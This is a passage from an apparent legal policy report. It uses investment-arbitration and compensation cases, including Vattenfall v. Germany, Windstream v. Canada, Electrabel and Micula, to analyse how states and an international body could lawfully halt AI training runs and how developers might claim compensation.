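Vattenfall, a Swedish company, took its complaint to international arbitrators as well as the German courts. It could do so because Sweden and Germany had both joined the Energy Charter Treaty, which provides for investor-state arbitration. RWE, E.ON and EnBW were German, so they could use only the German courts. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *A Battle on Two Fronts* (2021) compares the two routes.

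The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank institution that administers such cases, received Vattenfall's request for arbitration on 14 May 2012. Vattenfall alleged, among other things, that the statute had unlawfully expropriated its investments and breached the standard of fair and equitable treatment. It claimed €4.7 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*.

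The tribunal never decided Vattenfall's claim against Germany. One arbitrator resigned before the first session, after Germany questioned his disclosures. Germany later argued that EU law ruled out arbitration between an EU investor and an EU state, but the tribunal rejected this in August 2018. Germany then tried twice to disqualify all three arbitrators and failed, in 2019 and 2020, according to the case summary *Vattenfall AB and others v. Federal Republic of Germany*. The tribunal held a week-long hearing on damages by video in November 2020. Vattenfall was still selling production rights to other plants at the time, and had to reduce its claim after each sale.

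The parties suspended the case in March 2021 because they had reached a settlement. ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021) attributes the "extraordinary length" of the case to its complexity and the parties' conduct. The case had lasted nine and a half years and produced at least 47 procedural orders. Each side paid its own costs and half of the tribunal's.

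### The 2021 settlement

The government announced the settlement on 5 March 2021 (Amelang, 2021, *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*). The exact sums are in the published contract (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs*).

| Company | For unused production rights | For devalued investments | Total |
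|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425.4 million | None | €1,425.4 million |
| RWE | €860.4 million | €20 million | €880.4 million |
| EnBW | None | €80 million | €80 million |
| E.ON | None | €42.5 million | €42.5 million |
| All four | €2,285.8 million | €142.5 million | €2,428.3 million |

Vattenfall received less than a third of what it had claimed in the arbitration. The government valued its unused rights at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, the same price it used for RWE, which had no access to arbitration. Vattenfall received more than RWE because it had more unused rights. For the rights that Vattenfall sold to E.ON's nuclear subsidiary at €13.92 per megawatt-hour, the government paid only the difference.

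The arbitration may still have helped bring about the settlement, since the government wanted to end all the disputes at once and risked a much larger award. But the contract based the payments on the Constitutional Court's rulings, which had already established that RWE and Vattenfall were entitled to a remedy. At least in this case, RWE, a German company, gained as much from the domestic courts as Vattenfall, a foreign one, visibly gained from the treaty.

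In exchange, the companies had to drop all their pending cases over the phase-out, including the arbitration, and promise not to bring new ones. A company that broke this promise would have to repay the money. The sums already included any interest owed since August 2011.

### What a ban required that a pause did not

The ministry's orders and Parliament's statute needed different evidence. The Bonn court held that a general reassessment of risk after Fukushima could not justify the orders, because it did not show a specific possibility of damage at the plants concerned. The Constitutional Court accepted much the same reassessment as a reason for the statute, even though the accident had revealed no new danger in Germany. Parliament could respond to a change in the public's tolerance for risk, while a ministry had to show a danger that met the conditions of existing law. An AI halting body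 would be in the ministry's position and would need evidence about a particular run, or its type, to stop it. States could still agree by treaty to ban all large runs because they no longer accepted the risk.

Compensation also worked differently for the temporary orders and the statutory ban. For the orders, the owners had to show that the authorities had acted unlawfully and that they themselves had tried to avoid the loss. For the ban, they could recover even though ending nuclear power was lawful, but only for specific rights and investments, not for all the profits they might have made. Clean Energy Wire's *Legal disputes over the nuclear phase-out* had estimated that the utilities might claim more than €15 billion over the ban, and they received about a sixth of that.

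Some losses fell between the order and the statute, such as EnBW's in the seven weeks after the order ended and before the statute began. EnBW could hardly have planned for long-term operation then, since the government was already preparing the phase-out. An AI developer might face the same problem if a 30-day halt expired while governments were negotiating a permanent ban. Restarting could be pointless, and the developer would bear the expense of waiting unless the treaty extended compensation to the period between the halt and the ban.

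The first payments came about ten years after the statute. Under the contract, they were due a month after the law approving the settlement took effect, but only once the companies had withdrawn their cases. The upper house of parliament let that law pass on 25 June 2021, according to the Bundesrat's *Achtzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021). On 1 November, Vattenfall asked ICSID to close the arbitration, so the money was probably due around the end of the year, five years after the Constitutional Court first required a remedy.

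The parties could still agree on a value ten years later because the production rights were a known number of megawatt-hours that one company could sell to another. A half-trained model would be much harder to value after that long. An AI treaty could make valuation easier by creating tradable permits for stated amounts of computation, which would give a tribunal a market price from the time of the halt.

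## Moratoria and security bans before investment tribunals

Like Vattenfall in Germany, a foreign AI developer might be able to challenge a halt in arbitration. No investment tribunal has ruled on an AI training run, but tribunals have ruled on a moratorium on wind farms, a ban on drilling under a river and the cancellation of a satellite contract.

### Which developers could claim

A claimant needs a treaty between its home state and the host state, and an investment on the host state's territory. A US developer that trains in the United States therefore has no treaty claim against the US government.

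A developer would struggle to claim against a foreign government whose decision stopped its training run from abroad. In *Bayview Irrigation District v. Mexico*, Texan water users complained that Mexico had kept river water that should have reached them. The tribunal held that the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) did not protect investors whose investments lay entirely in their own country (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026, *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*). A developer in Texas would probably lose for the same reason if China halted its run by withholding a key to the data centre.

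Training abroad improves the developer's chances only in some countries. States have signed more than 2,500 investment treaties, but the United States has none with Britain, France, Germany or Japan. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 does not let American investors in Canada bring arbitration claims, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Windstream Energy LLC USA v The Government of Canada* (2026). The United States' trade agreement with South Korea does allow claims, and American investors in the online retailer Coupang have given notice of one.

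A developer could own its foreign data centre through a subsidiary in a third country that has a suitable treaty, but it would have to arrange this before a dispute was foreseeable. Philip Morris lost a case against Australia in 2015 because it had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when a dispute over plain cigarette packaging was already foreseeable.

Lightfoot and colleagues think that data centres which technology companies build or lease abroad would count as investments under most treaties. ICSID tribunals often look for a contribution of money or assets, some risk, a long duration and a benefit to the host state's economy. A developer that rents foreign chips for a three-month run might fail on duration, but tribunals often judge a project as a whole, so a local office and a multi-year contract would help. Arbitrators have hardly dealt with digital assets, so it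 is unclear whether a half-trained model counts as an investment in its own right.

### Expropriation, fair treatment and police powers

Tribunals treat a measure as indirect expropriation only if it takes away most of the investment's value or use and is more than "merely ephemeral". Lightfoot and colleagues doubt that Sri Lanka's week-long blocking of social media after the 2019 terrorist attacks would qualify. A 30-day halt to a training run might also be too brief to qualify.

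A claim for breach of fair and equitable treatment suits a short halt better than an expropriation claim, because the investor does not have to show that it lost most of its property. Almost 95% of investment treaties include the standard in some form. It covers arbitrary, unfair or discriminatory conduct, as well as broken promises on which the investor reasonably relied. A developer could use it if the host state stopped its training run but let a local rival continue a similar one.

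A developer's protection depends on the treaty's wording, though. NAFTA guaranteed investors only the minimum standard of treatment that customary international law requires, and the US–Korea agreement does the same. The award in *Lone Pine v. Canada*, published by italaw, records the US government's view that this minimum does not oblige states to honour investors' expectations. If that view is right, a developer relying on such a treaty would need to show something worse than a change of policy.

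States can also rely on the police-powers rule, under which genuine, non-discriminatory regulation to protect the public is not expropriation, so the state owes no compensation. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian methanol producer challenged California's ban on MTBE, a petrol additive that had contaminated groundwater. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory rule for a public purpose, adopted with due process, was not expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate in that way.

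The tribunal in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) applied the same idea to cigarettes. Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80% of each pack and allowed only one variant of each brand. The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim because the company's business kept enough of its value and the rules were a good-faith attempt to protect health. It also accepted that Uruguay could rely on evidence gathered under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty without repeating the research. A small host state with no laboratory for testing AI models could similarly argue that it was entitled to rely on the halting body's evidence.

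Under this rule, a foreign developer would normally recover nothing for a mistaken halt. It would have a better case if the halt was wrongful, because a state that skipped the hearing would struggle to show due process. The developer could also invoke the exception for specific promises if a ministry had attracted the data centre with a written assurance that the developer could finish its run.

Police powers protect a state less against a claim of unfair treatment than against a claim of expropriation. In the Uruguay case, all three arbitrators rejected the expropriation claim, but one thought the rule allowing a single variant was arbitrary and breached the standard of fair treatment.

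### The wind farm that Ontario left in limbo

The closest case to an overlong halt concerns Windstream, an American company whose planned 300-megawatt wind farm in Lake Ontario was never built. Windstream had a 20-year contract to sell the electricity to a public agency. On 11 February 2011, the government of Ontario imposed a moratorium on offshore wind, saying that it needed more research.

Windstream learned of the decision in a conference call that day. Officials assured it that the project was only on hold and would go ahead once the studies were complete. The same day, Ontario publicly announced that it would not proceed with offshore wind at all.

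The arbitrators did not find the moratorium itself wrongful. In their 2016 award, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, they accepted that Ontario was genuinely concerned about the lack of science on how far turbines should stand from the shore. The cost of electricity and an approaching election had also influenced the decision, but the arbitrators could not conclude that these were the main reasons. They reached this view even though Ontario had left Windstream uninformed for months while the company kept investing.

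Ontario's conduct afterwards was a breach. The province carried out few studies, dropped some for lack of money, and had no plans for more by the time of the hearing. Windstream's contract allowed either side to end it if the project ran more than 24 months late. By May 2012 the delay had reached that point, and no bank would finance the project. Windstream had proposed turning the project into a solar farm or a research pilot, but Ontario accepted neither.

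According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration award, Ontario could have finished the research, written proper rules and revived the contract, or it could have excluded offshore wind by law and ended the contract under the applicable rules. Ontario's failure to do either within a reasonable time was unfair and inequitable.

Ontario left the negotiations with Windstream to the electricity agency and gave it no instructions. This did not help Canada's defence, because the Ontario government had imposed the moratorium and could have instructed the agency. A ministry that halted an AI run and then referred the developer from one office to another would risk the same finding. Its position would be stronger if an international body that it did not control had the power to end the halt.

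The lesson for an AI treaty is that a state that halts a training run to allow tests should make sure the tests are carried out. The MIRI draft sets no deadline for them, but a tribunal could still ask whether inspectors had opened the checkpoint, what they had found, and why the halt continued. The developer would have a much easier case if the inspectors had stopped work in the second week and the halt had stayed in place.

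The tribunal awarded Windstream CAD 25,182,900 plus a contribution to its legal costs. The damages were about 5% of the CAD 475 million that Windstream had sought, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim because the contract was still in force and the company could recover its CAD 6 million security deposit.

The moratorium remained, and in February 2020 the agency's successor ended the contract. Windstream filed a second case that December, arguing that Ontario had now destroyed the investment instead of just damaging it, and asked for at least CAD 284.7 million. Transnational Dispute Management reports that the new tribunal rejected every claim on 20 April 2026 and left each side to pay its own costs. The tribunal held that the findings of fact in the first award bound both sides.

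The first tribunal's method of calculating damages was probably one problem for Windstream. The tribunal said the contract was still in force but gave it no remaining value, so paying for its loss in 2026 might have compensated Windstream twice. An AI developer that wins damages for a long delay therefore has reason to be careful about what the award covers. If the state later makes the halt permanent, a second tribunal may decide that the developer has already been compensated.

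Neither case could have restarted the project. NAFTA did not let tribunals suspend a disputed measure, and investors had to wait six months after the events before they could file, by which time a 30-day halt would have been over for five months. Windstream waited more than five and a half years from the moratorium to its first award, and the second case took five years and four months from filing to decision.

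### The ban on drilling under the St Lawrence

In the same year, Quebec took a more final step than Ontario by banning oil and gas exploration in part of the St Lawrence River and revoking the existing licences without compensation, according to CQDE (2022), a Quebec environmental law centre. Lone Pine, a company registered in the United States but headquartered in Canada, held an interest in one of those licences through a contract with a Canadian company. Lone Pine brought a NAFTA claim in 2013, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Lone Pine v. Canada*.

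Canada argued that Quebec had acted as a precaution. One study had found the area unsuitable for drilling, and another had identified large gaps in what scientists knew about shale gas. The river also supplied drinking water to about half the province's people. Lone Pine replied that neither study had dealt specifically with the stretch of river covered by the ban, and that Quebec's real motive was political. Canada answered that the arbitrators should not substitute their own view of the facts for that of officials and elected politicians.

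In November 2022, a divided tribunal rejected the claim. The majority did not consider the refusal to compensate inherently unjust. The claim was for more than $103.6 million, according to Mealey's *Canada Not Liable For Revocation Of River Fracking Permit, Tribunal Says*.

Haigh (2022), in *Partial Dissenting Opinion of Arbitrator David R. Haigh K.C*, called the same refusal "callous and unjust". The minister had said that the public would not support payments to oil and gas companies, and the legislature had passed the bill unanimously. Haigh thought that a government ending a right should consider what it had previously encouraged, and that a unanimous vote does not make the result fair. He also rejected the argument that Lone Pine had spent its money elsewhere, because he saw its earlier exploration on land as part of one programme that would have led to drilling under the river.

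That disagreement could easily recur over AI. A developer may spend a billion dollars on chips, data and earlier models, but only a few million on the run that the state stops. A tribunal taking a narrow view would count only the few million as the developer's loss, whereas Haigh's view is that it should also consider what the developer spent to reach that point.

Quebec ended the licences permanently and paid nothing, while Ontario had to pay because it never kept its promise to let a project resume. A finance ministry might conclude from these Canadian cases that a permanent ban is cheaper than a pause, but differences in the facts could explain the results. Windstream had a long-term contract with a public agency and direct assurances from officials, whereas Canada maintained that the Quebec licence holders had done no exploratory work in the area of the ban. Investment tribunals also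 do not have to follow each other's decisions.

### When a government says the measure was for security

Many treaties contain exceptions that let a state protect its essential security interests. Two tribunals reached different conclusions about one Indian decision. In 2005, Antrix, an Indian state-owned company, agreed to lease satellite spectrum to Devas, a communications company with foreign shareholders. The government had the deal cancelled in 2011, saying it needed the spectrum for the military and other public uses. Deutsche Telekom brought a claim under Germany's treaty with India, and a group of Mauritian shareholders brought one under Mauritius's treaty with India.

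The Deutsche Telekom tribunal rejected India's security defence. The Devas tribunal concluded that security accounted for 60% of India's decision and reduced the damages accordingly, as White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* explains. The wording of the treaties partly explains the difference. The German treaty allowed only restrictions "necessary" to protect essential security, while the Mauritian treaty covered any action "directed to" that purpose. It is much easier to show that a measure had a security purpose than that no milder measure would have worked.

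If a tribunal applied the 60% reduction to the $392.4 million loss from 100,000 idle chips, the developer could recover about $157 million. But the arbitrators in the Indian case could divide the frequencies because the government could assign some to the army and others to civilian services. An order to stop a training run can't be divided that way, so if officials feared that a model could attack power grids but also wanted to help a national champion, the tribunal would mostly be guessing what percentage to assign to each motive.

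A state without a suitable exception in its treaty can still plead necessity under general international law, a defence that Lightfoot and colleagues describe as hard to establish. The state must face a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, its action must be the only way to avert that danger, and it must not seriously harm another essential interest. An AI halt could fail the second condition if engineers could have isolated the dangerous part of the run and let the rest continue.

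*Huawei v. Sweden* may show more clearly how arbitrators treat security restrictions on advanced technology. In 2020, Sweden excluded the Chinese company's equipment from its 5G networks and ordered the removal of equipment already in place. Huawei filed its claim at ICSID in January 2022. It initially sought 5.2 billion Swedish kronor (about $550 million), according to the Swedish broadcaster SVT, as cited in Tech Observer's *Chinese IT major Huawei drags Sweden to court over 5G ban* (2022).

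Sweden asked the tribunal to rule on its objections before the main case, but the tribunal refused because the two overlapped too much (Law360, *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim*, 2023). The hearing ran from 25 November to 5 December 2024 (ICSID, *Procedural Order No. 8*, 2024). White & Case still listed the case as under way in 2026, more than four years after Huawei filed it.

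Huawei says the ban was arbitrary and disproportionate, partly because it went against the European Union's guidance on 5G security. Sweden says it followed the guidance. The European Commission, which led the work on that guidance, asked to take part. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024) allowed the Commission to submit 20 pages on the EU's security rules but denied it access to the case file and the hearing. The arbitrators noted that the Commission was not neutral, since it had already described Huawei as a high-risk supplier and endorsed bans like Sweden's.

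If a developer brings a claim against a host state, the body that ordered the halt might well want to explain its evidence. A tribunal could treat it as a useful source on what the AI treaty requires, but also as an organisation defending its own decision. If the body could not see the case file, it might not be able to answer the developer's technical objections, and the host state would have to answer them with less expertise.

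The Huawei tribunal also refused to hear the Commission on how much freedom EU law gives member states in security matters, because it had to decide how much deference international law required. A host state should therefore not assume that wide discretion under the AI treaty would bind arbitrators hearing a claim under an investment treaty.

In June 2026, a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the telecoms operator TDC NET, a Huawei customer, about $12 million for having to remove Huawei equipment from its network. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*, reports that the court considered the removal to go beyond ordinary regulation. TDC NET did not need a treaty to win compensation. A data-centre owner that lost rent because the state halted a tenant's training run might likewise do better in the local courts than the tenant does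 in arbitration.

### What lawyers expect for AI

Law firms have begun to apply these cases to AI. Lightfoot and colleagues, two of whom work at the law firm Cooley, expect more claims as governments regulate a sector that has already invested heavily. They think states will usually be able to defend limits on AI that threatens security or lives, including when the risks are untested and need further investigation. That defence would cover many halt orders. They see better prospects for investors when rules are sudden, arbitrary or retroactive, or when a government restricts a foreign technology to help domestic competitors.

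They also observe that tribunals tend to examine whether the process was fair more than whether the result was right. This would help a developer that received no reasons, but would be little use to one that had a full hearing and lost because of a bad test. White & Case similarly suggests that fair and equitable treatment could be relevant when a state restricts AI without public justification. Anthropic could have raised this point about the June 2026 letter if it had been a foreign company covered by an investment treaty.

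These firms may profit from the claims they predict, and Lightfoot and colleagues found that technology companies had brought relatively few treaty cases, with mixed results. They also note that such companies generally prefer to settle and often find it unattractive to sue the government of an important market.

Threatening a claim may still help an investor. Uber notified Colombia of a dispute in 2019 after an order against its ride-hailing service. A Colombian court revoked the order a few months later and Uber never began arbitration, though this does not show the threat influenced the judges. The amounts threatened can also be large enough to worry a small host state. After the Dutch government intervened at the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025 on economic security grounds, the company threatened a claim of $8 billion.

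### Pricing a project that never earned anything

Damages for a breach should put the investor in the position it would have been in without the breach. For a business that earns money, tribunals often use discounted cash flow. They forecast the net income for each future year and reduce it to reflect delay and risk:

V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here V is the project's value today, C is the expected net income in each year, and r is the discount rate, which is higher for riskier projects. For a halted project, the damages are V without the breach minus V with it.

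The value of an unfinished model depends heavily on the assumptions used. Suppose a developer expects the finished model to earn $2 billion after one year, puts the chance of a successful run at 80%, and uses a discount rate of 20%. The unfinished model is then worth about $1.33 billion. If the state's expert expects $1 billion and a 40% chance of success, with the same discount rate, the value falls to about $0.33 billion. These figures are illustrative, but real experts could disagree at least as much about a model that nobody has tested or sold.

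Windstream asked for its project to be valued by discounted cash flow, and had better grounds than most AI developers would. Its contract fixed its price for 20 years, and it pointed out that Ontario's own electricity agency had used the same method to value a cancelled gas plant. The arbitrators refused because Windstream still lacked permits and control of the site, and because an expert on wind finance had testified that the industry does not usually value projects this way before their financing is settled.

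The arbitrators instead looked at what buyers had paid for seven early-stage wind projects in Europe. The Permanent Court of Arbitration award sets out the calculation:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average price in the comparable sales | €0.06 million per megawatt |
| Median price | €0.08 million per megawatt |
| Price the tribunal chose | €0.07 million per megawatt |
| Value of 300 megawatts | €21 million, or CAD 31.18 million |
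| Deposit that Windstream could still recover | −CAD 6 million |
| Damages | CAD 25.18 million |

As a check, the arbitrators estimated that Windstream had spent CAD 8–10 million. They accepted a higher value because developers usually sell projects for more than they have spent on them.

A wind farm's value depended heavily on the project's stage. One with all its permits sold for up to about €0.2 million per megawatt, but one with its financing settled was worth around €4 million. An AI developer would therefore argue that its run was nearly finished and likely to succeed. The state would reply that the model still had to pass its safety tests, and that failing one at the end could leave it with no commercial value.

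Half-trained models also have no comparable market. Companies seldom sell a checkpoint by itself, and a price from even six months earlier could be badly out of date. A tribunal might instead award what the developer had spent on the run, plus market rent for the idle chips. This would be a cautious award, but the developer could prove these losses much more easily.

A large company could make a stronger case for lost profits with sales records from its earlier models. If each release had brought in similar revenue within a few weeks, those records would support a forecast of what the halted model would have earned. A start-up halted during its first big run would have no such records, although the halt might do it far more harm.

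Legal costs would also deter small claimants. Windstream reported spending almost CAD 6.5 million on its first case, about a quarter of what it won in damages. Arbitration would make little sense for a developer that lost $2 million on a short halt, even if its case were very strong.

### Treaty clauses that bar claims

States that create a power to halt training could also limit the claims that follow, using methods found in existing treaties. The EU's agreement with Canada provides that non-discriminatory measures to protect health, safety or the environment are not indirect expropriation, except in rare cases where their effect is manifestly excessive. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, lets a government block arbitration over tobacco control. Under the US trade agreement with Peru, a tribunal must accept the security exception whenever a government invokes it, so it cannot examine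 whether the threat was real.

A state can also remove arbitration altogether, as the United States and Canada did for each other's investors when they replaced NAFTA, but owners of existing investments still had three more years to bring claims, which allowed Windstream to file its second case. Many older treaties keep protecting existing investments for ten years or more after a state withdraws, so a government that wanted to avoid claims over today's data centres would have to act long before those claims would arise.

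A clause in the AI treaty would bind only the states that joined. If the host state joined but the investor's home state did not, the investor would keep its rights under the older investment treaty, and the host state might have to choose between ignoring the halting body and paying damages. The drafters would also need to state clearly that the AI treaty overrides earlier investment treaties between its members. Tribunals have generally read exceptions narrowly, so a vague reference to safety might not be enough.

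Investors would object that a complete bar on claims protects bad orders as well as good ones. The police-powers rule already covers honest, even-handed safety regulation, so the additional claims a bar would block are mostly those with some merit, such as a claim that officials halted a foreign company to help its local rival. The company would then have to rely on the same state's courts. That would make little difference in some countries, since RWE did as well in Germany's courts as Vattenfall is publicly known to have done under its treaty, but it could leave the company without a remedy in a country whose judges rarely rule against the government.

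Governments can answer that even a weak claim is expensive to defend. Canada won the second Windstream case but had to defend it for more than five years and pay its own lawyers. A small host state facing a claim for billions might hesitate to enforce an urgent order, which could be dangerous.

A narrower clause would address much of both concerns. It could bar claims over any halt that followed the treaty's procedure, including written reasons, a prompt hearing and regular reviews. Investors could still bring claims if officials skipped one of these steps or discriminated. They could not go to arbitration over a halt that was merely mistaken, so any payment for it would have to come from elsewhere, such as a compensation fund.

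### A standing tribunal

States have been negotiating wider reform since 2017 at UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law. One proposal is a standing tribunal with permanent judges and an appeal level, instead of arbitrators the parties choose for each case. Permanent judges would avoid some of the delay caused by appointing and challenging arbitrators, as happened in the Vattenfall case. An appeal level could correct contradictory rulings, although it could not have fully reconciled the two Indian cases, because the treaties were worded differently.

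The change would give AI developers only limited help. Only foreign investors could use the tribunal, and only against states that had accepted its jurisdiction. Appeals would lengthen some cases. Supporters of an AI treaty could ask for a special chamber with technical experts and short deadlines, but its judges would still apply investment law. They would decide whether a state had treated a foreign company fairly and how much it owed, usually long after the developer had finished or abandoned its run.

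## When a state stops a business because an international body told it to

A foreign developer that claims damages for a halt will probably sue the host state, which will probably answer that it only did what the halting body told it to do. Two investment tribunals have considered this defence in cases about state aid, the EU's term for government support that favours some companies over their competitors. Hungary won its case and Romania lost, though both had withdrawn such support because the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules, objected to it.

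### Hungary and the binding decision

Electrabel, a Belgian company, held a stake in Dunamenti, a Hungarian power plant. In 1995 the plant signed a contract that obliged a state-owned company to buy its electricity until the end of 2015, at prices that guaranteed a return. On 4 June 2008 the European Commission decided that such contracts were unlawful state aid and gave Hungary six months to stop the aid. Hungary's parliament passed a law that ended the contracts from 1 January 2009.

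In *Electrabel S.A. v. The Republic of Hungary* (2012), an ICSID tribunal held that Hungary was not liable for ending the contract. A state answers only for its own wrongful acts, and the arbitrators thought it would be absurd to penalise Hungary for doing what the Commission had ordered. But they relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, under which Electrabel had sued, and that treaty recognises EU decisions as binding on EU members. Ordinary investment treaties have no such provision for an AI halting body, so a host state could not simply use the same argument.

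The Commission's decision did not expressly require Hungary to end the contracts. The arbitrators inferred that requirement from 84 pages of reasons, and added that even if Hungary had misread the decision, it would not have breached the treaty unless its reading was irrational or arbitrary. This would help a ministry that received an ambiguous halt order and stopped the whole run when the international body had meant to stop only part of it.

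Electrabel also complained that Hungary should have fought the decision in the EU's courts. The arbitrators disagreed, partly because a lawsuit would not have suspended the decision. However, Dunamenti had been able to sue the Commission directly. A developer halted under the MIRI draft could not sue the technical body, so it would depend much more on its government's willingness to object.

EU law left compensation up to Hungary, so the arbitrators treated it separately. Hungary calculated that Dunamenti could no longer recover 147.5 billion forints of its investment and owed the state 125.4 billion in unlawful aid. It cancelled the debt but refused to pay the difference, about $117 million, or any larger sum that later figures might show. The arbitrators noted that Poland had apparently paid cash in a similar situation, and they postponed this part of the claim. In November 2015 they unanimously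 dismissed it too (Mathison, *Electrabel SA v Hungary*, 2015). Electrabel had filed its case in June 2007 (IISD, *ICSID tribunal dismisses final claim for compensation*, 2016), so the dispute took more than eight years.

The expropriation claim, by contrast, failed because the plant still worked and sold electricity. Electrabel had argued that the contract was a separate investment and that Hungary had destroyed all of it. The arbitrators replied that, by that reasoning, an investor could always prove expropriation by dividing its investment into small enough parts. A developer that presented its half-trained model as a separate investment would face the same objection.

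The arbitrators found no expropriation, so they never had to address Electrabel's best precedent, *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000). The tribunal in that case held that a state must pay for land it takes to protect the environment, even if it does so to meet an international obligation. A host state could therefore have a good defence for a 30-day halt but a much weaker one for a halt long enough to amount to expropriation.

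### Romania and the membership talks

Companies that invested in certain poor regions of Romania could get tax benefits, including an exemption from customs duties on raw materials. The benefits were to last until 1 April 2009 in the region where Ioan and Viorel Micula, brothers with Swedish nationality, built a food business. In return, investors had to create jobs and stay for twice as long as they received the benefits. Romania abolished most of the benefits in February 2005 because it wanted to join the EU.

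In its negotiating papers, the EU asked Romania to "align" its unlawful aid schemes with EU rules, but never explicitly ordered it to end the customs exemption. By mid-2003, Romania's negotiators understood that they had to end the exemption before the talks could conclude.

The ICSID tribunal in *Micula v. Romania* (2013) found that Romania had acted reasonably in almost every respect. Romania had a sensible policy and very little bargaining power. But a majority held that it had treated the investors unfairly, because it had led them to expect the benefits for the full period. The tribunal also found it unreasonable that Romania kept the investors' obligations in force after removing nearly everything they received in exchange. A host state would risk the same finding if it stopped a training run but kept enforcing the developer's promise to create jobs at the data centre.

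The investors won 376.4 million lei, or about $116 million, according to UNCTAD's *Micula v. Romania (I)*. This was 14% of their claim.

| | *Electrabel v. Hungary* | *Micula v. Romania* |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Binding decision addressed to Hungary | Requests during membership talks |
| Price of refusing | Breach of EU law | Delay or loss of EU membership |
| State's choice | None about ending the contract, some about compensation | Legally free to refuse, but with little room to negotiate |
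| Promise to the investor | 20-year contract with a state-owned buyer | Benefits until April 2009 |
| Outcome | No liability | About $116 million |

The binding decision probably mattered most to the difference in outcome, since a 20-year contract is at least as firm a promise as a tax scheme. The decision gave Hungary a complete defence for ending the contract, whereas Romania had chosen EU membership over its promise and had to bear the cost. Romania could fairly object that it had little more practical freedom than Hungary. A small state that depends on imported chips might say the same if the halting body merely "advised" it to stop a run.

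### When paying the award is also illegal

Romania paid part of the award. In March 2015 the Commission ruled that the payment was itself unlawful state aid, forbade Romania to pay the rest, and ordered it to recover what it had paid, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Micula Case*. The investors had this ruling annulled in 2019, but the Court of Justice of the European Union reversed the annulment in *Commission v European Food and Others* (2022). In October 2024 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission, as Wolters Kluwer's *Yet Another Chapter in the Micula Saga* reports. The investors appealed that December, arguing among other things that the EU had violated their right to property.

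The Commission had warned the arbitrators of this, testifying that it would treat compensation for the lost benefits as unlawful aid and demand it back. The arbitrators awarded damages anyway, since their task was to apply the investment treaty. The problem has continued with other awards. *EU probes Romanian payout in green energy arbitration case* (Micheletti, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating whether Romania may pay €42 million to solar investors who won an arbitration.

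An AI treaty could create the same trap if it banned government support for dangerous training and the halting body regarded damages as support. A sentence in the treaty permitting compensation would prevent this, but EU state aid rules would still apply within the EU. According to Lexxion's *Compensation for Non-payment of State Aid Can Constitute State Aid*, damages fall outside those rules only if a public authority acted unlawfully and the payment does not replace withdrawn aid. An EU government could therefore pay fairly safely for an unlawful halt, but might need the Commission's approval to pay for one that was lawful but mistaken. Germany's first compensation law for nuclear operators never took effect because the Commission did not give a binding answer.

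### Whose act is it?

The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, has written two sets of articles on responsibility for unlawful acts. Neither is a treaty. Courts often rely on the 2001 articles on states, but much less practice supports the 2011 articles on international organisations.

Under the 2001 articles, a state is responsible for the acts of its ministries, courts and parliament. If a ministry cuts the power to a cluster, that is normally the host state's act, regardless of who asked for it. An exception covers an organ that one state lends to another. For example, Britain is not responsible for the decisions of the Privy Council, a court in London, on final appeals from independent Commonwealth countries. The *Electrabel* tribunal applied this exception by analogy and treated Hungary's compliance as the EU's act. The analogy is strained because Hungary had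 not lent its parliament to the Commission. A host state would do better to rely on the tribunal's simpler point about binding orders.

Under the 2011 articles, an organisation is responsible for its own decisions. It is also responsible if it evades one of its obligations by requiring or authorising its members to do what it could not lawfully do itself. An earlier draft also covered recommendations, but the ILC removed them from the final text. A body that only recommended a halt would therefore rarely be responsible for what the host state did next.

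The articles also prevent states from avoiding responsibility by acting through an organisation. If a government got the halting body to stop a foreign company's run so that a domestic rival could catch up, the government could still be responsible for evading its obligations under an investment treaty.

These rules would help a developer only if the halting body had broken an obligation. The body would probably not be a party to any investment treaty, so the AI treaty would have to create the obligation, for example by requiring a hearing and written reasons. The body would also need money to pay compensation, because member states do not normally owe an organisation's debts. After the International Tin Council collapsed in 1985, the English courts refused to let its creditors recover from its members.

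### Why suing the body usually fails

The ILC's articles do not create a court, and international organisations can usually claim immunity in national courts. *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* seemed to weaken that protection in the United States. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, had lent money for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen said the plant had polluted their surroundings and that the IFC had failed to enforce the loan's environmental conditions.

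A US law of 1945 gives international organisations "the same immunity" as foreign governments. That immunity was almost total in 1945, but foreign governments have since lost it for commercial activities. In February 2019, the Supreme Court ruled seven to one that organisations had lost it too. In their paper *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, Perkins and Pei (2019) thought that organisations now faced a substantially greater risk of lawsuits, but that the full effects would take some time to appear. They also noted that an organisation's charter can give it more protection than the 1945 law. Their law firm had defended the older, wider immunity on behalf of a development bank.

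The villagers still lost. The D.C. Circuit's *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) held that the core of the case was the plant's operation in India, even though the IFC had approved the loan in Washington, so the commercial exception did not apply. In April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. The parties had spent seven years arguing over immunity, and no court had ruled on whether the IFC was negligent.

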